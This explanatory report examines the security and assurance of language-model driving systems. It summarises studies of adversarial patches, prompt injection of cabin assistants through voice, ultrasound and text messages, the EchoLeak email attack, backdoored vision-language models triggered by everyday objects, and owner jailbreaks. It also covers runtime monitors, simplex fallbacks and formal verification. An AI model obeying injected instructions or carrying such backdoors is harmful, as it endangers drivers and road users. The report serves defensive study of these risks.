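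In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a physical attack without access to the target model's parameters. They stuck printed, patterned patches on a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle, and had two small robots drive three routes on a purpose-built track. Dolphins, a vision language model, chose each manoeuvre, and a second language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them.

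That is a large drop, but 5 of the 18 ordinary runs also failed, so the drivers were weak even without patches. The experiment also compared patches only with no patches. Testing a harmless patch of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering part of a stop sign.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the same team attacked LMDrive, a language model that drives in closed loop, by digitally altering its camera images. Its driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.3 to 40.0. The team then tried eight defences, including compressing the image, removing noise, correcting extreme outputs and adding safety reminders to the instructions. A network that removes noise did best overall.

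| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, noise removal | Attack, least effective of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| DriveLM | 53.6 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
| LMDrive | 49.3 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The rows use different scales, so only figures within a row are comparable. Noise removal recovered about 80 per cent of the loss for LMDrive, half for Dolphins and 6 per cent for DriveLM. One kind of image smoothing left two of the models worse off than they were with no defence, probably because it removed useful detail along with the attack. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that a filter that protected another company's model will protect its own.

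### What a cabin assistant hears and reads

Cabin microphones pick up the driver, the passengers, the radio, a phone on loudspeaker and, through an open window, people outside. Some also turn ultrasound, which people can't hear, into a signal in the range of speech. The speech recogniser produces a plain transcript that doesn't show who spoke, so an attacker needs only a sound that reaches the microphone. The car could then do whatever the assistant is allowed to do, which for Tesla's Grok includes making calls and opening the glovebox.

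With several microphones, software can estimate which seat a voice came from. It can also subtract the sound of the radio, because the car has the audio signal it is playing. Recognising the driver's voice adds some protection, but a recording or synthetic copy of that voice may pass the check. The 1,000 staged attacks in the sample requirements would be a reasonable test of these defences, but even a perfect result would not show that they stop kinds of attack the testers didn't think of.

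Attackers can also reach the assistant through messages and web pages. If the driver asks the assistant to summarise a text message, the message becomes part of the model's input, alongside the carmaker's instructions. An attacker who controls the message can include instructions in it. The attacker doesn't have to be near the car or know that the recipient is driving.

A case from office software shows that this works outside the laboratory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act through other software, describes a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written e-mail could make the assistant expose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft patched the vulnerability in 2025. The survey also explains that permissions matter because an injected instruction makes a chatbot produce misleading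 text, but can make an assistant with access to other software carry out an action.

The experiments with CHAI and the other attacks used photographs, simulators and research vehicles, so they cannot show whether a similar message could make a production car steer or brake. That depends on what the carmaker has connected to the assistant. If the assistant can only read messages and play music, an injected instruction can make it do only those things. In a car such as XPENG's, where a "Master Agent" joins the cabin model with the driving model, engineers have to establish what can pass between the two.

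The strongest measure is to enforce the limits in ordinary code outside the model. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool only the permissions it needs, running actions in a restricted environment and asking a person to approve risky ones. The following limits are illustrative.

| Action | What an attacker could achieve | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the music | A distraction | None beyond a maximum volume |
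| Send the car's location | A stranger can follow the driver | The driver approves the recipient on the screen |
| Change the destination | The driver heads for a place of the attacker's choosing | The old route stays active until the driver accepts the new one |
| Switch off the defroster | The driver sees less of the road | The car refuses while the windscreen is fogged |
| Change lanes | A collision | The driver moves the indicator stalk, and a separate system checks the neighbouring lane |

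The carmaker can have these limits tighten automatically whenever the assistant has read something from outside. It can also split the work between two models. The first reads the message but cannot trigger any action, and passes on only fixed fields, such as a name, a time and an address. The second can act but never receives the message. An attacker can still falsify the address, but cannot pass an instruction to the second model as long as the code checks each field.

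Asking the driver to confirm an action has its own weaknesses. The screen must show the command the car will carry out, because a hijacked model could write a harmless summary of a harmful action. If the car asks too often, drivers will approve requests without reading them. Reading also takes their eyes off the road. Confirmation therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences, and confirming with the stalk is better than using a dialogue box.

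A driving model can also receive text. In the RoboDriveVLM experiment, adding a command from the driver changed the average path error only slightly, but a small average change doesn't rule out large changes in the few scenes an attacker would pick.

### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

Some attacks happen during training, before the car is built. In a poisoning attack, someone who can add examples to a model's training data tries to teach it a wrong response. A supplier who trains the whole model has more control and can build in a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. In both cases, engineers can't find the hidden behavior by inspecting the model's parameters.

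In the best-known experiment with driving VLMs, *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) acted as a dishonest supplier. They trained a backdoor into two general-purpose VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so that the models would recommend sudden braking or sudden acceleration when an everyday object such as a football or a traffic cone appeared. They tested the models only on images, not in a vehicle. On driving images with the object edited in, the backdoor worked in 57 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the object and the response. On real photographs of people holding a red balloon, it made LLaVA-1.5 recommend sudden acceleration in 92 per cent of cases.

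An ordinary acceptance test would miss this. On VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about images, the clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.8 per cent and the manipulated versions scored between 79.6 and 79.7. A test on driving scenes would be more likely to catch it. In the balloon example, the manipulated LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration in 1.1 per cent of unedited driving images. At one decision a second, that would happen about 40 times an hour, which no test driver could overlook. MiniGPT-4 was harder to catch because, for three of the five objects, it never recommended acceleration in 1,000 ordinary images.

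Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Ni and colleagues retrained one manipulated model on up to 3,000 clean driving images, and the attack's success rate fell close to zero. They argue that this takes almost as much effort as adapting a clean model, which companies that buy finished models want to avoid. This matters less to a carmaker that adapts the model to its own cameras anyway. However, they tested only one trigger object, the football.

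Distilling the model into a smaller one for the car does not reliably remove a backdoor. If the trigger is a traffic cone, the training scenes probably contain many cones, and the smaller model would learn the dangerous response to them.

A carmaker can also record where each dataset and model came from, and compare the model with an independently trained one on the same scenes. A digital signature on the model file proves that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier was honest or that its training data was clean.

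### Cloud links and updates

If the assistant's model runs in a data centre, every answer crosses a mobile network. An attacker who impersonated the server could replace the answers. Encryption with certificates lets the car verify which server it is talking to, so the attacker would have to break into the server itself, which is harder but would affect every car connected to it. Blocking the connection is much easier because a cheap radio jammer can do it, so no function that the car needs for safe driving should depend on the connection.

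An attacker could also delay answers by searching for inputs that make a reasoning model take as long as it did in the York experiment's worst case. The time limit on answers protects against this too.

An attacker can also use a connected cabin system to reach the rest of the car. In 2015, two American security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. They entered through its entertainment system and reached the steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The attack did not involve a language model, but its lesson applies to cabin assistants. A gateway between the cabin and driving systems should pass only a short list of permitted messages, so that an intruder who controls the assistant can do only what the assistant was allowed to do.

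Updates need similar care because they can replace the model. The carmaker signs each update with a secret key, and the car installs it only if the signature matches. The car must also reject old versions, or an attacker could reinstall a signed release with a known flaw. Signatures don't protect the car if someone steals the key or inserts a malicious change before signing. Carmakers therefore keep keys in protected hardware, require more than one person to approve a release, and send it to a small group of cars first. UN rules also cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates.

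### The car's own user

Owners and drivers have more access to a car than almost any outside attacker. They can spend months trying different requests, and the car is meant to accept their voice commands. A driver who wants the assistant to exceed a speed limit, silence the warning that tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, or secretly record passengers might try a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its rules.

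The model's own refusals are a poor barrier to misuse because they depend on what the user tells it about its situation, which it has no dependable way to check. Ni and colleagues needed only a false reassurance about the situation to get ordinary language models to write dangerous driving advice, which they used to train their backdoored models. In DrivingBench, the general-purpose models drove a real car reliably only after the team had removed hints that the car was real.

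The limits that contain an injected message also work here, except for confirmation by the driver, which is useless if the driver is the one attempting the misuse. The code has to refuse such actions outright, and the assistant should have no connection to the system that monitors the driver's attention. Owners also have physical access to the car, so an assistant's permissions should not be stored in a file that anyone with a laptop can edit.

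Much misuse involves no bad intent. A driver may ask the model whether they can close their eyes for a few minutes while a level 2 system is steering, and believe a wrong answer. ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, while ISO/SAE 21434 deals with deliberate attacks. For questions about the driver's duties, a fixed answer written by the carmaker is safer than one the model composes.

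### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker learns about the defence. The right test is therefore to give an attacker full knowledge of the defence and measure how well the attack still works.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that varying the wording of questions would not reliably protect a model from image attacks, although they were not testing this as a defence. On standard questions, a common image attack called PGD lowered DriveLM's score by 14.1 points. When the team asked each question in five different wordings, PGD lowered the average by only 1.7 points, but an attack they had designed to work across different wordings still lowered the score by 6.6 points.

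The tests of actual defences described above were easier to pass. Wang and colleagues used the same attack settings against all eight of their defences, and Ling and colleagues report no attack redesigned to get around their masking or written instructions. Ni and colleagues report no backdoor built to survive retraining. Burbano and colleagues propose filters and further training but leave both for future work. These results are best read as upper limits on how well each defence works.

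Some defences can be proven to work under certain assumptions. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting one from image recognition, which limits how much any small region of an image can influence the result. Its guarantee covers every possible patch up to a certain size. An attacker can respond with a larger patch, and the limit may also make the car less responsive to real road signs, which are small regions that need to have a large influence.

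Permissions in ordinary code and checks by other sensors force an attacker to find a second weakness, because wording or a pattern that fools the model doesn't change what the gateway lets through or what the radar measures. Even so, an attacker who knows that the car brakes whenever the camera and the map disagree can create a disagreement deliberately. Stopping without reason is itself a hazard on a motorway, so the car's response has to depend on its speed and the traffic behind it.

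## Can the rest of the car contain a wrong output?

A wrong output harms nobody until the car acts on it, so a carmaker can install ordinary programs that block or replace the output before it reaches the car's controls. These programs work well if a simple rule separates safe outputs from dangerous ones and they have information about the road that doesn't come from the model, but they work poorly if judging an output takes the same understanding of the scene as producing it.

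### Separating the cabin from the driving functions

The simplest protection is to give the model no direct connection to the steering and brakes. If the cabin assistant runs on one computer and the driving functions on another, a gateway between them can block every message that isn't on a fixed list. Suppose the list contains only a lane-change request with two fields, a direction (left or right) and the time at which the driver spoke. The gateway discards any message that has a third field, gives a direction such as "slightly left", or has a time more than a second old. Whatever the LLM writes, the driving computer can receive only a request to change lanes to the left or to the right.

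On a shared computer, the separation has to come from software. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several systems, gives each system its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time. A cabin model that crashes or gets stuck in a long answer therefore can't delay the brakes. ISO 26262 calls this freedom from interference, and the carmaker has to demonstrate it.

A fixed list can't catch a permitted command that is wrong, such as "left" when the driver said "right". A list also can't check a VLA's path, because 50 points can be arranged in endless ways. For these outputs, the car needs a component that evaluates the content.

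### A simple controller behind a complex one

The simplex design pairs an advanced controller, here the VLA, which normally drives, with a baseline controller simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A decision module runs alongside them and must switch to the baseline controller early enough for that controller to keep the car safe. At motorway speed, a controller that takes over 50 metres before an obstacle cannot stop in time.

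*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the baseline controller doesn't have to match the VLA's abilities. It may only need to slow down in its lane and stop, and it never has to overtake or find a parking space.

The decision module is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks another component's output during operation and can block or replace it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two other kinds of monitor. Environment monitors detect conditions known to cause trouble, such as bad weather, and health monitors check for signs of trouble inside the model. In dense fog, an environment monitor could switch the VLA off before it plans a bad path.

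The car's response to an alarm depends on the function. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) lists a controlled stop, a switch to a backup, and reduced operation, in which the car slows down, leaves a longer gap and alerts the driver. Even during a controlled stop, something has to steer the car. Braking at 4 m/s² from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) takes 7.5 seconds and 112 metres. The fallback therefore needs its own power supply and computer, and a stored path for the stop in case the sensors fail too.

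### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a white trailer that blocks its lane. The VLA mistakes the trailer for open sky and proposes to continue at the same speed. In this example, a checker examines a new path ten times a second.

1. The VLA sends 50 points for the next five seconds, along with the time at which the cameras took the images.
2. The checker tests the form of the message. All 50 points must be there, each must consist of valid numbers, and the images must be recent.
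3. It tests whether the path stays on the road and whether the tyres can deliver the steering and braking it requires.
4. It locates obstacles with radar and lidar, without using the VLA's interpretation of the scene, and finds a stationary object 150 metres ahead.
5. It calculates whether the car could still stop after following the path for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 147 metres from the trailer. Stopping takes just over 135 metres, including half a second to respond, so the checker accepts the path.
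6. The car follows the path for a tenth of a second, and the cycle starts again. In the fifth cycle, the next step would leave only 135 metres. The checker rejects the path, and the baseline controller brakes.

The tests in the second step don't require any understanding of traffic. The full-size test vehicle in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) uses similar ones. It brakes if the learned driver returns an invalid number, if camera images stop arriving, or if the car leaves a predefined area. The learned driver can't override these rules.

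The checker examines only the next tenth of a second, so the VLA has time to correct itself. If the VLA detects the trailer in the third cycle, it can brake without the checker intervening. A checker that tested the whole five-second path for collisions would reject the path in the first cycle. The car could then brake more gently, but the checker would also reject harmless paths, because other road users may have moved within those five seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing filters that test for future collisions and others that test whether a fallback remains possible.

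The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) tries to replace a rejected path with another before it brakes. The system uses the new path only if that path passes the checks, and keeps monitoring for hazards while the car drives it. If no path passes, the system brakes. The braking doesn't have to pass the checks, so this last resort comes with less assurance than the paths it replaces.

The car also needs a rule for returning control to the model. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simplex switch around LMDrive, a language model that drives in the CARLA simulator. After a violation, the baseline controller drives for at least 20 steps, or about one second, and returns control only when the car and the model's output meet the conditions again. Without this minimum, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

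### The safe following distance

The stopping distance in the example comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

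d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

- d is the minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car (zero if the result is negative).
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- b is the least it brakes afterwards.
- B is the most the front car brakes.

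The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term because the front car also moves forward before it stops. With both cars at 30 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds,

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

With a response time of 3.09 seconds, GPT-5.2's average in the York test,

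d = 92.7 + 9.5 + 163.6 − 56.3 ≈ 210 metres

A car that relied on such a slow model to notice the vehicle ahead braking would have to stay 210 metres behind, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap. If a separate checker measures the distance and applies the brakes, the formula uses the checker's response time instead of the model's. The model can then take three seconds to choose a lane while the car stays 79 metres behind.

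When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to accelerate by at most a during the response time and then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the rule formally, including for cars that drive towards each other in the same lane.

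The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls from 79 metres to 39. If the formula sets no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the distance grows to 135 metres. By comparison, the familiar two-second gap would be 60 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between caution and usefulness and want regulators to settle the values. The proof also assumes that the measured distance and speeds are correct, so it doesn't protect a car whose sensors miss the vehicle in front.

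### What a monitor does to the error budget

In the earlier calculation for the spoken lane change, q was the share of wrong commands that nothing else stops. A monitor makes q smaller, so the model may fail more often. For a planner with a limit of one hazardous event in 100 million hours, a monitor that misses 1 dangerous output in 1,000 allows

10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ dangerous outputs an hour

or one in 100,000 hours. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours instead of 300 million. At 400 hours per car, 750 cars could complete them in a year, compared with 750,000 cars without the monitor. The monitor needs evidence too. It would have to stop about 3,000 representative dangerous outputs without missing one.

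This calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model fails. Suppose both use the same camera and a share s of the model's dangerous outputs comes from dirt on its lens, which also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses

s + (1 − s) × 0.001

of all dangerous outputs.

| Dangerous outputs with a shared cause | Missed by the monitor | Dangerous outputs the model may produce | Failure-free hours needed |
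|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1 in 1.1 million hours | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| All | 100% | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |

A shared cause behind just 1 per cent of the dangerous outputs makes the requirement on the model 11 times as strict.

Separate cameras don't guarantee independence, because some scenes are hard for any system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands rarely add up to a system that fails once in a million. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes are hard, each channel fails in a tenth of those, and neither ever fails in the rest. Each channel then fails in 1 of 1,000 scenes overall. Even if their failures within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in

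0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 scenes, a hundred times as often as the simple product suggests.

A planner and a learned monitor trained on the same data can fail on the same scenes. If the recordings contain no overturned trailers, both may fail to recognise one, even if they use different cameras. Some designs also share the input. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) is a learned model that receives the same inputs as the model it checks. It may learn where that model tends to go wrong, but a damaged image affects both.

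Littlewood and Rushby also show when multiplying failure probabilities is justified. If one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults, the system's failure probability is at most the other channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple channel contains a fault. A few lines of code that compute the RSS distance might qualify, but the software that detects the vehicle ahead would not, because everyone expects it to miss one eventually. Littlewood and Rushby point to a similar weakness in aviation. A poor algorithm for filtering sensor data caused an Airbus A330 accident in 2008, and that part of the system had no differently designed backup.

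Even a well-measured miss rate can become outdated when the driving model changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it "illusory" to measure a monitor's miss rate once and multiply it by the failure rate of each new driving model. They simulated a car with a learned driver and a monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking, and repeated the simulation at different stages of the driver's training. Further training could make the monitor less effective, because the driver's remaining errors were the kinds the monitor handled badly.

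For example, an old model might make 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres, of which the monitor stops 99, leaving one crash. A new model might make only 20, of which the monitor stops 18, leaving two. The car then crashes twice as often, even though the new model makes a fifth as many dangerous errors. A carmaker therefore has to test the model and monitor together after every update.

### What tests of monitors have found

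*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes three measures for a monitor: how much danger it removes, how much danger remains, and how much it impairs the system's normal work. The third matters because a monitor that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first two.

Yang and Wang tested their monitoring framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), on an ordinary pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Engineers write a rule in a formal notation, and software turns it into a small monitor. In this test, the rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. Checking the rule took less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time.

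In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of a fault. FAME caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 per cent. In one, low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. FAME missed the other two failures because the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that mistake.

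With only 31 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent, so the test is far too small to support the 1 in 1,000 used above. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. That is one false alarm in 28 drives, which is too many for a monitor that brakes. The monitor also relies on the detector's output, so its rule has nothing to check when the detector never reports a pedestrian. Yang and Wang counted alarms rather than avoided collisions, and their detector was not a generative model.

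Li and colleagues found that adding a monitor can make a car drive worse. They gave a version of LMDrive an emergency brake with a standard threshold, which triggered it whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. The driving score fell from 32.49 to 22.02. The car kept stopping unnecessarily until the simulator declared it stuck. It completed 33.7 per cent of its routes, down from 44.9 per cent, and incurred heavier penalties for infractions. LMDrive drove poorly even without the brake, and they tried only one threshold, so the result doesn't show that emergency brakes make driving worse in general.

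Li and colleagues' simplex switch never intervened in 96 logged runs, but the software around it may have made the driving worse. The switch was meant to intervene if the planned path contradicted a turn instruction or if the car got stuck, and neither happened. But the software permanently capped steering at 80 per cent of the maximum. With better scene descriptions, LMDrive scored 40.45 without this software and 35.74 with it. Li and colleagues conclude that the cap prevented sharp evasive manoeuvres. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without the cap, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

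### What carmakers have built

NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for the core driving and runs a conventional one in parallel for redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA calls the conventional system "safety-certified" and says the learned one includes its Alpamayo VLA. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software. Judging by its name, the evaluator helps decide when the car may follow the learned system.

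None of these descriptions gives figures for how often the conventional system overrules the learned one, how many dangerous paths it misses or how often it intervenes needlessly. The CLA has won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme, and NVIDIA presents its software as part of that success. The award is independent evidence that the car protects people well, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous paths the conventional system misses. Measuring that would require giving the conventional system dangerous paths from the learned one and counting how many it stops.

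It is also unclear how independent the two systems are. NVIDIA says they provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But the conventional system may also use machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report describes the older, modular approach to automated driving as using several neural networks for perception. If the conventional system in the CLA works this way, its networks could share training data with the learned driver. BMW's level 3 system follows a similar principle, and BMW has at least published its method for calculating the combined risk.

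### Can a checker make an unverifiable model acceptable?

Supporters of checkers argue that engineers don't have to prove that a VLA is safe if they can prove that the car will never act on its dangerous outputs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the aim as reducing how much the learned component has to be trusted. A checker can be short, fixed and fully documented while the model it checks changes every few months.

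Yang and Wang present FAME as a practical route to certification. They suggest pairing a model that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent components, but if one meets ASIL B, the other must meet at least ASIL B. There is no accepted way to show that a VLA meets that level. If the VLA gets no rating, the monitor, its fallback and the perception they depend on must meet ASIL D by themselves.

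The sceptics' main objection also concerns perception. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that it has perceived its surroundings correctly. A checker needs its own perception to find the trailer. Radar may be enough to detect a car moving ahead on a motorway, but recognising a pedestrian behind a parked van, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, takes cameras and a learned model. The checker then becomes nearly as hard to verify as the system it checks.

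Making the rules stricter doesn't solve this. A pedestrian on the pavement could always step into the road, so a checker that assumed the worst would make the car crawl past every bus stop. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor that warns about every input, which is safe but performs badly. On a road, such a monitor may not even be safe, because a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues describe this as frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles, but their simulation left such crashes out.

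The false alarm rate therefore has to be extremely low. If a checker examines ten paths a second and 1 in a million of its decisions is a false alarm, each car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would brake needlessly about 1.4 million times a year. If 1 in 10,000 of these stops caused a rear-end collision, the fleet would have about 140 such collisions a year.

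The supporters have the better case where most dangerous outputs break a rule that a car can check with simple measurements, such as keeping a distance or staying in a lane. This is true of much of motorway driving. In a city, the danger more often depends on what someone is about to do. A checker can still limit the car's speed and catch gross errors there, but it cannot confirm that the model has judged the situation correctly.

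Developers could use a second VLM to judge the scenes that simple rules can't, but it might make the same mistakes as the first and would need time to answer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. A slow second model is better suited to conditions that change over many seconds. It could recognise an unfamiliar roadworks layout from a distance and slow the car early, while the radar still controls emergency braking.

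## What can testing and proof show before release?

Because a monitor can't catch every misjudgement, a carmaker also needs evidence about the model itself, most of it before customers drive the car. Engineers can prove properties of a network mathematically, test it in chosen situations, search for its faults, measure its uncertainty, or read the explanations it generates for its driving. These methods support different claims, and all become harder to apply when the model is large and its output is open-ended.

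### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. A tiny network is enough to show the method. Its input x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right). Its output y is how hard the car brakes, in m/s². Between them are two units:

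h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes the range of x through the network. Each unit then lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because y could reach 2 only if both units were 1 at once, which can't happen.

A verification tool can narrow the range of y by splitting the range of x. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1, so the property holds everywhere. The tool can also replace each unit with a straight line that never falls below it. h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

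The leading tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases. The bounds are quick to compute but become loose in deep networks, and every split adds work. In the worst case, each unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Eight teams entered the annual competition for neural network verification tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven entered the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that a network satisfies a given property or by finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. The table shows its results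 on four benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence leaves its class unchanged | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A barely visible change to an image leaves its class unchanged | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | A small change to an image leaves the recognised sign unchanged | 0 | 36 | 9 |
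| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to all of them leaves the class unchanged | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, since the tool proved every property of the largest network in the table. Transformers are harder because they multiply intermediate values with one another. VLMs and VLAs are also built from transformers, but the competition's two examples have only two or three layers and classify 32-by-32-pixel images with about 60 per cent accuracy. Alpamayo 1.5, with 10 billion parameters, is about 130,000 times as large. The result of 123 out of 200 is for hard cases, because the benchmark's designers had removed images that a basic method could settle. However, the tools are still far from being able to verify a production VLA.

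Proofs are even harder for a generative planner. A proof covering every possible path of the Qwen planner would have to treat all 150 values of the random starting points as inputs and track their ranges through ten passes.

The sentence classifiers come closest to handling spoken commands. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them. The tool then checks every point in a box that encloses the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. It found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but many points in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. Even a successful proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

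A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. ACT, another entrant, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most images with counterexamples. On a different benchmark, ACT received penalties for 7 of its 72 answers. Rounding can also matter. In a set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so they disagreed on at least one problem. No tool received a penalty, presumably because the rules allow a counterexample to miss the required output by up to 0.0001.

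### Why "drive sensibly" is not a formula

A verification tool needs the property it checks to be written as a statement about numbers. Engineers can do this for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks' five inputs include the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, so an engineer can write a rule about a slow aircraft far away.

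To write a formal requirement about a child who is about to step into the road, an engineer would have to define every arrangement of pixels that shows such a child, which is the problem the network was trained to solve. Most image properties in the competition therefore require that small changes to one particular image leave the output unchanged. Proving this doesn't show that the original output was correct, and the proof doesn't cover the image the camera takes a second later.

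Yang and Wang show that turning "detect pedestrians reliably" into a precise formula can narrow the requirement. Their monitor's rule set a minimum confidence for nearby pedestrians, so it missed those that the detector classified as statues. They propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue, though this would not cover pedestrians mistaken for posters. A simulator can check the new rule because it stores where the pedestrians are, whereas a car on the road has only its own perception.

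Sensible driving depends on other people's intentions and on local habits, such as when to let someone merge. Engineers can prove that a system follows some rules of sensible driving, such as keeping a safe following distance, but no known finite list of such rules covers all of it.

### How engineers choose scenarios

In a scenario test, engineers judge the car's behaviour in one situation at a time, so they don't need a complete definition of good driving. They start with a description of the situation, such as "the car ahead stops in its lane", which may come from a hazard analysis, a crash report or a recorded drive. They then list what can vary, including the speeds, the distance, the weather and the light, and choose values for each test.

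Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. Engineers commonly compromise by including every pair of values in at least one test, which takes only a few dozen tests. This will expose a fault that appears whenever fog and a dark-coloured obstacle coincide, but may miss one that also requires a wet road. A claim of "100 per cent coverage" then refers only to pairs of values on the engineers' list and excludes any factor that nobody listed. Werling and colleagues note that engineers can never be certain a pedestrian detector will meet its requirement under a new combination of conditions.

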